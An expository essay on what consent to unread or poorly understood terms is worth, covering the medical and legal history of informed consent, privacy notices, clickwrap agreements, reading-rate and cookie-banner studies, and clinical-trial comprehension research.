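# Consent to terms that people do not read or cannot understand, from website agreements to bargains with AI

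## What consent does and how a notice came to stand for it

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them, or takes on a new obligation. Patients consent to operations, volunteers to drug trials, tenants to leases, and app users to terms of service. Companies, hospitals and researchers justify much of what they do to people by pointing to such consent. They mostly obtain it by publishing or handing over a document and treating a signature, a click or continued use as agreement, a practice called notice-and-consent. Few people read the documents, and many who try cannot understand them. Contract law, privacy law and medical ethics each have a literature on what this kind of agreement is worth, and the same problem now arises when people make bargains with AI systems and may have no way to grasp the consequences.

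### Permission and obligation

In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach disorder. Some weeks later the house physician found a lump. By her account, the doctors told her they could not identify it without examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination and told them there must be no operation. While she was unconscious a surgeon removed a tumour. Gangrene followed in her left arm, and she lost several fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her, but the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital, so on appeal the judges had to take her story as true. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Court of Appeals of New York in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), stated the rule that a surgeon who operates without consent "commits an assault, for which he is liable in damages", except in an emergency where the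 patient is unconscious. (She lost anyway. She had sued the hospital, and the court held that the surgeons were not its servants.)

Cardozo classed the wrong as trespass, not mere negligence, so the surgeon could commit it even if he operated well. If she had agreed, the same operation would have been ordinary medicine. The rule survives in current law. In an abstract reprinted by LexBlog (2026), the legal scholar Ken Simons writes that actual consent removes the wrong in battery, assault and false imprisonment.

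Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, writes that people create obligations for themselves by promising and rights for others by consenting. Someone who promises a neighbour fifty dollars for clearing the gutters, for example, owes the money once the gutters are clear, and owed nothing before. Her phrase "moral magic" refers to how odd it is that a mere decision can create obligations or rights. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, borrows her examples, in which consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Larry Alexander, replying to Hurd in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agreed that consent alters other people's obligations, and that a person who could not alter them would not be fully autonomous.

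The usual explanation for why people should have the power to consent starts from their rights to keep others out of their bodies, homes and belongings. If nobody could ever lift those rights, they would also rule out a dental check-up, a hug or a game of football. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls this the Gate Opener Model. He thinks it is incomplete because it leaves out what people gain from recognising one another's consent, but he does not dispute that control over these rights matters.

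Healey also separates permissive consent, which releases someone from a duty, from binding consent, such as agreeing to the obligations in a contract. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser, 2022) similarly distinguishes consent, which frees the person who receives it, from a promise, which obliges the person who makes it. A single click on terms of service may do both, permitting a company to record a user's location and pass it to advertisers while committing the user to pay for renewals and to take disputes to private arbitration instead of a court. People can ordinarily withdraw a permission for the future by changing their minds, but they cannot cancel a debt that way. So a user who deletes the app may stop the tracking but still have to arbitrate a dispute over the last bill.

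Even valid consent does not always make an act permissible. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) imagines a man who borrows a friend's car to catch a flight. The friend's consent removes the objection that the car is hers, but taking it might still be wrong if her family badly needs it that week.

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. Hurd takes consent to be an act of will, a purpose directed at the particular thing the other person is to do (passages reprinted in barnoldlaw's law blog post *Magic*, 2019). Alexander's *The Ontology of Consent* (2014) also places consent in the mind, as the waiving of one's objection, and treats spoken words or a signature as evidence of the waiver. On the rival "behavioural" view, as Renzo describes it, the person must form the mental state and also communicate it, or at least try to.

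This dispute matters less for online terms than one might expect, because both camps require something in the mind and so would regard a click with no decision behind it as a misleading sign of consent. Keiser, however, argues that mental states and outward signals can each create permissions independently, depending on the context, so a signal might sometimes release another person from a duty regardless of what the signaller privately thought. But she too holds that consent is always about some act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* similarly defines consent as agreement to an act "under a certain description". Someone who accepts forty pages unread has a very vague description in mind, perhaps no more than "whatever it takes to use this".

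### The five elements

Medical ethics has the most developed account of valid consent, meaning consent that succeeds in changing what is morally or legally allowed. Labels vary a little between authors, but most lists come down to five elements:

1. Capacity: the person is able to understand the decision and to make it.
2. Disclosure: someone gives the person the information that bears on the decision.
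3. Understanding: the person grasps that information, as distinct from having heard it or had it on a screen.
4. Voluntariness: the person decides without force, threats or manipulation controlling the outcome.
5. Authorisation: the person actively gives permission, which is more than going along with what someone else has decided.

Authorisation is the least obvious of these. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) compares a patient who goes along with a doctor's orders to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child complies but does not give permission. To authorise something, a person must knowingly use their own authority to let another act and take on some responsibility for what follows.

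Faden and Beauchamp warn against reading the list as a definition. A surgeon who needs an operation in her own specialty can give well-informed consent though nobody discloses anything to her, because she already knows. Disclosure earns its place mainly as a route to understanding. (How much understanding valid consent requires is a dispute of its own.)

They also point out that "informed consent" has two meanings, and that a consent can meet one without meeting the other. In the first, a person intentionally authorises a treatment or an experiment, with substantial understanding and free of others' control. In the second, a consent is informed if it satisfies the rules that the institution or the law applies. Their example is a nineteen-year-old who, after long discussion, gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised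 the operation as fully as anyone could, but her consent has no legal effect. Far more often, a patient signs a form that meets every rule without really authorising anything.

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) argues that the standard for consent can be set too high or too low. Nobody could meet a standard of full disclosure and complete understanding, but if a patient's signature on a form is enough, everyone who signs has consented and the term "loses all moral significance".

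### From the operating table to the consent form

Cardozo's rule covered very little of the list. As LSU Law notes, he required only that a patient consent, and the idea that the patient must also be informed came later.

The consent requirement for research came with *The Nuremberg Code*, which judges drew up in 1947 when they tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code* opens with the rule that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity, be free of force, fraud and duress, and have enough knowledge and comprehension to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". Before accepting consent, the experimenter must explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods, and the hazards one could reasonably expect. The Code thus includes all five elements of consent in some form. It also makes whoever initiates,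 directs or engages in the experiment personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent, a duty they cannot delegate with impunity.

Only one of the Code's ten points is about consent. Most of the others restrict the experimenter even when the subject is willing. One forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable a subject, except perhaps when the physicians are also subjects.

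In ordinary medicine, American courts developed the doctrine of informed consent. It entered US case law in 1957 with *Salgo v. Stanford University*, according to Katz and Holder in *Informed Consent*. The Salgo court said that informed consent required a full disclosure of facts, but left open which facts. One answer was that doctors had to tell patients whatever doctors customarily told them. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead required doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, reasoning that choosing a treatment is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician".

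These cases benefited patients considerably, but they also pushed the law towards disclosure, the element of consent that a court can check most easily. A judge can establish what a doctor said or wrote down much more easily than what a patient understood. In 1976 the US Supreme Court, in *Planned Parenthood of Central Missouri v. Danforth*, accepted giving information about the procedure and its consequences as the meaning of "informed consent". Faden and Beauchamp call the legal doctrine primarily a law of disclosure.

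In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden report, pollsters asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Asked a related question, 9 percent mentioned the patient's making a choice. Among members of the public, 21 percent said they had no idea what informed consent was, and a popular answer was that it meant letting the doctor do whatever he thought best. Hospital staff called getting a patient's signature "consenting the patient".

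### From fair information practices to the privacy notice

Data protection followed a similar path, starting from a broader idea than notice. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, worried about government and business databases, proposed a code of fair information practices. The code prohibited secret systems of personal records. It let people find out what a record held about them and how the holder used it, and correct it. Organisations had to keep their records reliable and guard against misuse. They needed a person's consent to use information collected for one purpose for another, but their other duties applied whether or not anyone consented.

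When commerce moved onto the web in the 1990s, notice was the part that spread. According to Solove, companies began posting privacy policies voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the practice under the name "notice and choice". In a 1998 report to Congress, the agency called notice the most fundamental of the fair information practices and observed that users could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen". It then gave the notices some force by treating a broken privacy promise as a deceptive trade practice. This held companies to their promises but did much less to control what they promised, so a company that promised little had few commitments the FTC could enforce this way.

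In 1999 Congress adopted the model in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires banks to send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some data sharing. By 2023 about a dozen states had passed similar consumer privacy laws. Such laws usually treat a person who does nothing as having agreed.

Rothchild (2018) sets out the theory behind this before attacking it. Users are supposed to read the policies, avoid companies whose practices they dislike, and so reward the better ones. He then looked at the twenty-five most-visited commercial websites and found that their practices were nearly the same. All of them collected visitors' locations, and twenty-three shared user data with third parties. A user who objected could switch to a site with similar practices or give up most of the web.

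The European Union set stricter rules in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must show it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person may withdraw it. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. The others include performing a contract and pursuing the company's "legitimate interests", so a European company can often process personal data without consent.

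### What a click records

Most online agreements take one of three forms. Two of them, clickwrap and browsewrap, are named after shrink-wrap, the plastic film around boxed software, whose licence supposedly took effect when the buyer tore the film open. In clickwrap, the user clicks a button or ticks a box that says "I agree", with the terms in a scrolling window or behind a link. In browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link, often at the foot of the page, and include a statement that anyone who uses the site accepts them. The third form falls between these two and consists of a notice in small type beside a sign-up button, such as "By creating an account you agree to our Terms". A single click both opens the account and accepts the terms.

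Set against the five elements, the company's records look like this:

| Element | Clickwrap | Notice beside a sign-up button | Browsewrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | presumed | presumed | presumed |
| Disclosure | terms, or a link to them, next to "I agree" | a link near the button | a link somewhere on the site |
| Understanding | presumed | presumed | presumed |
| Voluntariness | presumed | presumed | presumed |
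| Authorisation | a click on "I agree" | a click on "Sign up", presumed to cover the terms | presumed from use of the site |

Even the entries for disclosure are generous, because they show only that the company made terms available, not that the terms reached anybody. Solove notes that a website could easily log whether a visitor opened the privacy notice and for how long. US law does not require this, which he likens to burying one's head in the sand. Some sites make users scroll to the bottom before they can click the button, but do not measure how fast they scroll.

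Clickwrap at least provides evidence of authorisation, because it records an act whose stated meaning is agreement. Contract lawyers call such an outward sign assent, and it can exist whatever the person had in mind. A click on "Sign up" is weaker evidence, because the user had another reason to press the button. Browsewrap records no separate act of agreement. Courts consider these differences when they decide which terms to enforce. The GDPR's ban on pre-ticked boxes also improves the evidence of authorisation, but it does not help people understand the terms.

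A signature on a hospital consent form is also poor evidence that the patient understood it. But a doctor can notice that a patient is confused and explain again, while a website shows the same terms to millions of people without anyone there to see whether they understand.

Mary Schloendorff knew what she was permitting and what she was forbidding, and on her account the surgeon overrode her. With online terms, there is usually a clear sign of agreement, but it may not reflect any decision. Some people do not understand the terms because they never opened a text they could have followed. Others would not understand however long they read, because the text is too difficult for them or because nobody can yet say what will follow from accepting it. One could hold all of them to the whole document, or say that they have authorised nothing. Solove's "murky consent" is an attempt at a position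 in between. Whether the document comes from a website, a hospital or an AI system, the question is what an agreement authorises when the person who gave it did not or could not understand it.

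## Why people click "I agree" without reading

A recorded click does not show whether anyone opened the terms, so researchers have mostly relied on logging what people do online and inviting them to join fictitious websites.

### How many people open the terms

Much of the best evidence concerns software licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, used browsing records from a panel of American households who had agreed to install a program that logged each web page they visited and how long they stayed. The final version of the study covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence.

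An earlier draft, which covers 66 companies, describes the method in detail. Bakos and colleagues used records from January 2007 and left out companies that made buyers click "I agree", because they wanted to see who would look at a licence unprompted. To separate shoppers from people who had come for a software patch or to watch the adverts, they tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed at least two pages, someone who viewed at least five, and someone who began to pay. The choice made little difference. Of 120,545 visits of at least two pages to sellers of paid software, 55 included the licence. Of the 3,534 monthly visits in which someone began to pay, 6 did (0.17 percent), the highest rate they found for paid software under any definition.

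A licence counted as opened if the visitor stayed on the page for at least one second. Half of the people who opened one left within about 29 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words long and would take an ordinary adult eight to ten minutes to read, so 29 seconds is enough for about a twentieth of it.

The study has limitations. People who let a research company log their browsing may care less than most about what they agree to. The researchers could not tell from the log whether a buyer already knew the terms from an earlier purchase, and in 2007 few people had a smartphone. Other researchers have found higher rates. Behavioural Insights Ltd (2019), a British research company, reported that existing estimates of how many people open terms or privacy policies range from under 1 percent to roughly 20 percent. Self-reports are less useful. In a survey of 147 students that Bakos and colleagues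 describe, 60 percent claimed to skim or read parts of a contract before entering into it.

Making licences easier to find seems to have little effect on how many software buyers open them. The American Law Institute, a body that drafts model legal rules, took seriously the possibility that buyers couldn't find the licences. In 2009 it approved principles asking online sellers to put an "I agree" button next to the licence, hoping that more buyers would then read it. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), tested this on the same browsing records, this time with 47,399 households and 81 sellers. Buyers who had to click "I agree" beside a link to the licence opened it more often, by an average of 0.36 percentage points. More than half of that rise comes from one of the six estimates she averaged, which rests on 205 buyers, three of whom opened the licence.

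A Spanish version of her companion study, *Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado* (2017), sorts the shopping visits by how far the licence was from the ordinary route to a purchase:

| Where the licence was | Shopping visits | Visits that opened it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link beside a required "I agree" | 4,513 | 7 | 0.16% |
| One click away | 8,110 | 23 | 0.28% |
| Two clicks away | 9,185 | 1 | 0.01% |
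| Three clicks away | 49,079 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Four or more clicks away | 1,395 | 0 | 0% |

Burying a licence does seem to make people somewhat less likely to read it. But the highest reading rate was under three in 1,000, and the rate was no higher where buyers had to declare that they agreed.

Putting the full text on the screen does not help much either. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* describes the logs of about 2,500 people installing consumer software, who had to get past the licence screen to continue. The median time on that screen was six seconds.

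Marotta-Wurgler also studied shoppers who did open a licence. She scored each licence on twenty-three terms, adding a point for each term that was better for buyers than the law's default rule and subtracting a point for each that was worse. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012) reports that shoppers who read a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. Her records contain only about forty shopping visits in which anyone opened a licence, so she could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that people who read terms may not act on them.

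Browsing logs record real purchases, but researchers who use them cannot control the sellers' terms. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a 2016 working paper, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch avoided this problem by inventing a social network and asking people to sign up. According to The Fiscal Times' *Did You Just Give Away Your Firstborn Child?*, they made its privacy policy and terms of service as long as LinkedIn's, and the two together would take about 45 minutes to read. The Slippery Rock Gazette's *It's Worse than We Suspected* reports that about 74 percent of participants skipped the privacy policy and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The average for the terms of service was 51 seconds.

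Those terms let the network share all its data about users with the US National Security Agency and required users to give up their first-born children as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98 percent of participants missed these clauses. A few people may have noticed the clause about the child and dismissed it because no court would enforce it, so the reading times are probably better evidence of whether people read the terms than the sign-ups are.

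PC Pitstop, a software company, put a clause in its licence offering money to anyone who read that far and got in touch. Ayres and Schwartz report in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014) that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000. The offer was a publicity stunt without controls, but it was a fair test in one respect, because people who hadn't heard of the prize could not have been reading the licence to win it.

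### What reading would cost

Lack of time, as well as laziness, may explain why people agree to terms without reading them. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American internet user would need to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. Policies on the 75 most popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They used industry figures on monthly browsing to estimate that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. At ten minutes each, reading the policies would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online.

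(The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its own inputs produce 244, and so does a later account from Cranor's university, Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, says there that she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them.)

When McDonald and Cranor timed people looking for one simple fact in a policy, the company's street address, the typical search took a little over six minutes. At that rate, even skimming a year's policies would take 154 hours.

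They then estimated that the time needed to read every policy in full would cost each user $3,534 a year, or $781 billion across the United States, where all online advertising brought in about $21 billion at the time. The $781 billion figure depends heavily on the assumption that an hour of reading costs twice the average wage at work and a quarter of it at home. If all the reading took place at home, the total would fall to about $240 billion, which is still more than eleven times the advertising revenue.

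Nobody has to read everything, of course. For a single document, the test is whether the expected benefit of reading exceeds the cost:

chance that reading changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the time

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that reading the terms would lead her to buy elsewhere, and that doing so would save her $200. Reading is then worth $2 to her. If it takes half an hour and she values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her $10. She would break even if the chance were 5 percent or the saving were $1,000. Even at McDonald and Cranor's much lower rate for leisure, $4.48 an hour, the half hour costs her $2.24, slightly more than reading is worth.

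Reading an agreement changes a customer's decision only if the agreement contains a bad term, the customer spots and understands it, and another company offers a better deal. If the chances of those are 10 percent, 50 percent and 20 percent, reading has a 1 percent chance of changing the decision. When every competitor uses similar terms, the chance of a better deal is close to zero, so reading is almost no help in choosing what to buy.

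Reading is more worthwhile when more money is at stake. If a mortgage has a 1 percent chance of containing a $20,000 mistake, reading it is worth $200, enough to justify ten hours at the same rate of $20 an hour.

Shoppers behave a little as if they had done this calculation. Bakos and colleagues found that people were more likely to open the licences of small companies and free programs, which they had more reason to suspect. But Marotta-Wurgler found that readership was low even for products costing $500 or more. She thinks that not reading may still be rational, since most terms matter only in unlikely events.

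People who haven't read a document have to guess whether it is worth reading, and their guesses are not bad. When Ayres and Schwartz compared what Facebook users expected of its terms with what the terms provided, users were right about many of them. A few terms were worse than users expected. Reading would have been useful for finding those terms, but users who skip the document have no way of knowing they are there.

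A person who decides that reading the terms isn't worth the effort can be sensible rather than careless. But she still doesn't know what she has accepted, and informed consent requires that knowledge.

### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

If reading is not worth the effort for most people, perhaps they can rely on the few who read anyway. Economists call this the informed-minority argument, and its best-known version is Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde's, from 1979. A seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers must offer both the same terms. If enough readers would refuse to buy because of a bad term, the seller loses more by including it than he gains from everyone else, so he leaves it out and non-readers benefit too. Opponents of consumer regulation have often relied on this argument, and some judges have as well.

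How many readers is enough? Suppose a seller makes a margin of m on each customer, and a bad term would earn him an extra s per customer. A share r of his customers read the terms, and all of them leave if they find the bad one. Without the term he earns m from every customer. With it he earns m + s, but only from the share 1 − r who stay. The bad term pays if

(1 − r)(m + s) > m, which rearranges to r < s / (s + m).

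Suppose a seller's margin is $19 per customer and the bad term adds $1. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5 percent. With 1,000 customers, he earns $19,000 on fair terms. If he adds the bad term and two readers leave, he earns $20 from each of the other 998, or $19,960. His earnings fall back to $19,000 only if 50 readers leave, which is 25 to 50 times the one or two in 1,000 who opened the software licences.

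By the same formula, if the margin is unchanged and one or two people in 1,000 read the terms, readers could keep out only bad terms worth less than about two to four cents per customer to the seller.

Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation for an actual licence term, a year of maintenance and support. They put its cost at about a fifth of the product's price and concluded that roughly 20 percent of shoppers would have to read the terms before a seller would include it for their sake. In Schwartz and Wilde's illustration, a third of buyers had to be comparing offers.

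Most of the assumptions in the formula overstate the informed minority's influence. It assumes that everyone who opens the terms reads and understands them, and that every reader then leaves. If only a share *a* of readers leave, the threshold rises to s / (a(s + m)), so when half of them leave it is 10 percent instead of 5. If fewer than one reader in twenty leaves, the term is profitable even when every customer reads. If Marotta-Wurgler's finding that readers bought just as often under one-sided licences is right, the market would be in that position.

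Even the highest estimates of readership make less difference than they seem to. If 20 percent of customers opened the terms, a quarter of them would have to find the bad term and leave over it before the seller lost money. That is possible but unlikely when people spend 29 seconds on a licence.

The formula may understate readers' influence if they are businesses that buy a hundred copies each, because losing one would hurt the seller more. But a seller who can identify the readers can privately offer them better terms and keep the bad ones for everyone else. Readers may also have different priorities from other customers, as a company's lawyer might care about liability and hardly at all about privacy.

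Reading terms also creates a free-rider problem. A reader who gets a bad term removed does all the reading herself, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. So even if readers could protect everyone, a market would tend to have too few of them.

The better reply to the arithmetic is that sellers also have to worry about customers who complain and write reviews, journalists who look for scandals, and regulators who can investigate. *Blind Consent?* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011) describes how Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using material its users had deleted. Hardly anyone noticed until a consumer blog drew attention to the change. More than 38,000 users then joined a protest group, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation. One reader with an audience can evidently have as much effect as thousands of ordinary readers, and the formula does not account for this.

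Bakos and colleagues checked whether software shoppers learned about licences from 25 popular websites that carried reviews or consumer news. In 148,552 browsing sessions, they found three people who had looked at anything about licence terms. Two were downloading a program that analyses licences, and the third was looking at a joke licence. This does not rule out public anger disciplining companies after the fact, as in the Facebook case, since that doesn't require anybody to consult a review before buying. But it does require a term shocking enough to make the news, and a clause about where disputes must be heard rarely is.

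Sellers do seem to hold back somewhat. An earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licences, summarised by Bakos and colleagues, found that almost all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, but many stopped short of the harshest terms the law would allow. In NYU Law's interview *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler says that licences buyers could see only after paying were no worse than those they could see beforehand. If readers kept sellers honest, the licences shown after payment should have been worse, so something else must be setting the terms, perhaps reputation, the law or habit. She also suggests that many people who run small businesses take some pride in what they do and are not trying to get every last cent from a contract, a possibility economists tend to leave out.

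Reputation and regulation may well pressure sellers into offering tolerable terms to people who don't read them, but the customer's click adds nothing to that pressure.

### How the request steers the answer

People ignore the terms discussed so far on the way to what they want. Cookie banners interrupt them and ask for a decision. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. European law generally requires websites to ask permission before using them. Asking people directly might show what they want.

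In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues describe three field experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. They varied where a cookie consent banner appeared, which choices it offered and how it presented them. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they were offered a yes or no choice than when they had to allow each category of cookie, or each company, separately. Designs that nudged people towards accepting, for example by highlighting one button, also had a large effect.

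In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested consent notices on 40 participants. Moving the "reject" button from the first screen to the next raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed controls on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference. The sample was small, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but Utz and colleagues found effects in the same direction in a much larger study.

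The websites in these experiments asked for much the same permission, and only the presentation changed. If the answers of more than a fifth of people depend on whether "reject" is on the first screen or the second, those answers are poor evidence of how they feel about tracking. A high rate of consent may mainly reflect the layout a company chose. Companies also have every reason to choose the layout that produces the most consent, and Nouwens and colleagues found that few resisted. Of 680 consent notices on popular British websites, only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements they drew from European law.

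*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes consent fatigue, in which people become less and less sensitive to requests for consent because the requests are so frequent and complicated. The paper is summarising earlier research, not reporting new measurements, but the time involved suggests why this would happen. Someone who met a banner on each of McDonald and Cranor's 1,462 sites and spent five seconds dismissing it would lose about two hours a year. If she read for ten minutes at each site, she would lose 244. Clicking whatever makes the banner go away saves time, but once it is a habit she will probably treat the one request that matters, such as an app's request for her medical records, like all the others.

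Some people would click "I agree" even if they had read every word, because they cannot do without the service. McDonald and Cranor point out that a buyer can compare the privacy policies of three bookshops that stock the same book, but that Wikipedia has no direct substitute. Neither does a social network that all one's friends use, or the platform on which a student's university runs its courses. Reading the terms may still help people decide how to use such a service, for example by keeping certain photographs off it, but it cannot help them choose between accepting and refusing when refusing is not a practical option. Better disclosure would not solve this problem, because it concerns voluntariness, the fourth of the five elements.

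Plaut and Bartlett asked 182 American undergraduates about the agreements they click through online, and the great majority said they did not read them. Among the most common reasons were that the agreements are too long, that they are all the same, and that people have no choice but to agree. In a second study, Plaut and Bartlett built a simulated music website and changed the agreement, or what people believed about it, to counter these reasons, and more people read it. When they shortened the agreement, people understood more of it and more of them rejected it.

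Refusing was easy in the experiment because the students lost little by walking away from a music site that existed only for the study. Fewer would probably have refused in real life. But the students who refused the short version had the same button in front of them as those who accepted the long one, so at least some people who click "I agree" would apparently refuse if the terms were short enough to take in.

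## What people understand after the terms are explained

Most people who accept website terms never read them, so studying them cannot show how much a good explanation would help. Clinical trials are a better test, because explanation should work there if it works anywhere. Before people join a trial, a doctor or nurse normally talks them through a consent form that an ethics committee has checked, and participants have a reason to listen because their own health is involved.

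### What trial participants know

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of what people in trials had understood. The studies covered 135 groups, mostly adult patients or the parents of child patients.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
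| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| They could have another treatment if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Randomisation means that each person's treatment is chosen by chance, as in a lottery. A placebo is a dummy treatment, such as a sugar pill, that some participants receive for comparison. Almost half of participants did not understand one or the other, and a quarter did not realise they were in a study. Two-thirds understood the risks by the researchers' measures, but only 54.9 percent could name a risk.

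Each of these percentages covers understanding of a single item, and they come from different sets of studies. If they described a single group, at most 52.1 percent of its members could have understood everything, because only that many understood randomisation. The share would be lower if any of them did not understand another item.

Having a lot at stake did not seem to help people understand. Critically ill participants were less likely than others to know that they were in a study, how it might benefit them, or even one of its risks. People with less schooling were less likely to understand randomisation, placebos or their freedom to leave.

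Understanding had not improved in thirty years, although researchers had tried many times to improve consent. Tam and colleagues suggest four possible reasons: people already understand as much as they can, trials have become more complicated, researchers have not tried hard enough, or the review had too little data to detect a change. The first reason is hard to believe, because in several experiments people understood more when researchers gave them a better form or a longer conversation.

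Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed a smaller and stricter set of 14 studies, excluding interviews and any survey that only asked people whether they felt informed. Understanding varied widely. Only 10 percent of participants understood randomisation in an Argentine study by Bertoli and colleagues, compared with 96 percent of one group that Harrison and colleagues questioned about an American HIV vaccine trial. In Mali, Krosin and colleagues found that 85 percent of urban participants but only 21 percent of rural ones knew that taking part was voluntary.

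Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect patients in ordinary care to understand even less than trial participants, since doctors probably explain trials more thoroughly than routine treatment. That is plausible, but they had no studies of ordinary care to check it against.

### What the tests measure

Part of that variation must come from the tests. In 13 of the 14 studies, participants had to answer from memory, and in one of those, some answered as much as five years after they had consented. Consent should be judged by what a person understood when she signed, but someone who understood the trial then and has since forgotten the details would look as if she had never understood it.

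The exception was an Italian study by Ponzio and colleagues, who let people look up the answers in the consent form. All the participants knew they could withdraw. On the trial's benefits, the share of correct answers ranged from about 35 to 97 percent, depending on whether people found the right passage. So some of what looks like poor understanding may be forgetting, or trouble finding information in a long document.

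Forgetting is probably not the main problem, though. Tam and colleagues found that later testing was associated with worse results on only two points, confidentiality and naming a risk. They detected no such association for randomisation or placebo, the two items people understood least.

Tests can also overstate how much people understand. If half of a group know the answer to a true-or-false question and the other half guess, about 75 percent will get it right. Tam and colleagues found that participants scored lower when they had to explain in their own words the purpose of the study and whether they were free to refuse or leave. Nobody knows how far the two kinds of error cancel out, so the figures in the table are best read as rough estimates.

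People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the Argentine study, 51.4 percent of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 percent had a high level of knowledge. A patient who thinks she has understood has no reason to ask a question. Others have questions but are afraid to ask them, as 10 percent of participants admitted in a Canadian study by Pope and colleagues.

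### Mistaking a trial for treatment

Some research participants can repeat what the consent form says and still misunderstand the study they have joined. In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined the term "therapeutic misconception" for the belief that researchers make decisions about a participant's care purely for that participant's good.

That belief is roughly correct in ordinary care. A doctor picks the drug she thinks will suit the patient and changes the dose if it doesn't. Grisso (2002), in *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception*, explains why researchers often can't do the same. To find out whether a drug works, they may have to assign it at random, give some people a placebo, keep both doctor and patient from knowing who got what, and hold to a fixed dose. Each of these methods makes the results more trustworthy but reduces the personal attention a patient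 would normally expect.

*False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) describes what participants in psychiatric research believed about their treatment. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, 60 percent of the 88 people questioned did not know that treatment was assigned at random, and 40 percent expected the researchers to assign it according to each participant's needs. Half thought the researchers would adjust their dose to suit them, and 44 percent did not realise that they might get a placebo.

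One of Appelbaum's interviews shows how the misconception can persist after a good explanation. A 25-year-old college graduate had joined a trial that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She described all three groups without prompting and said that assignment would be random. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she said she had no idea, and added, "I hope it isn't by chance". She could define "random" correctly and would probably have scored full marks on a questionnaire, but she decided that the researchers weren't using random assignment in her own study.

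*When Does Therapeutic Misconception Affect Surrogates' or Subjects' Decision Making* (Dunn and Palmer, 2017) mentions another participant, who believed the placebo would go only to people who "might not need medication". The interviews took place immediately after consent, so the participants had little time to forget what they had been told.

Some researchers objected at the time that this was to be expected from psychiatric patients. But Appelbaum's group later interviewed people in trials for cancer, heart disease, arthritis and other conditions, and found the misconception there too. In 2012 they published a ten-item questionnaire for measuring it, which they had tested on participants at four American medical centres. About half showed some sign of the misconception. The most common form, at 35 percent, was the belief that a researcher's most important task is to help the people who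 take part.

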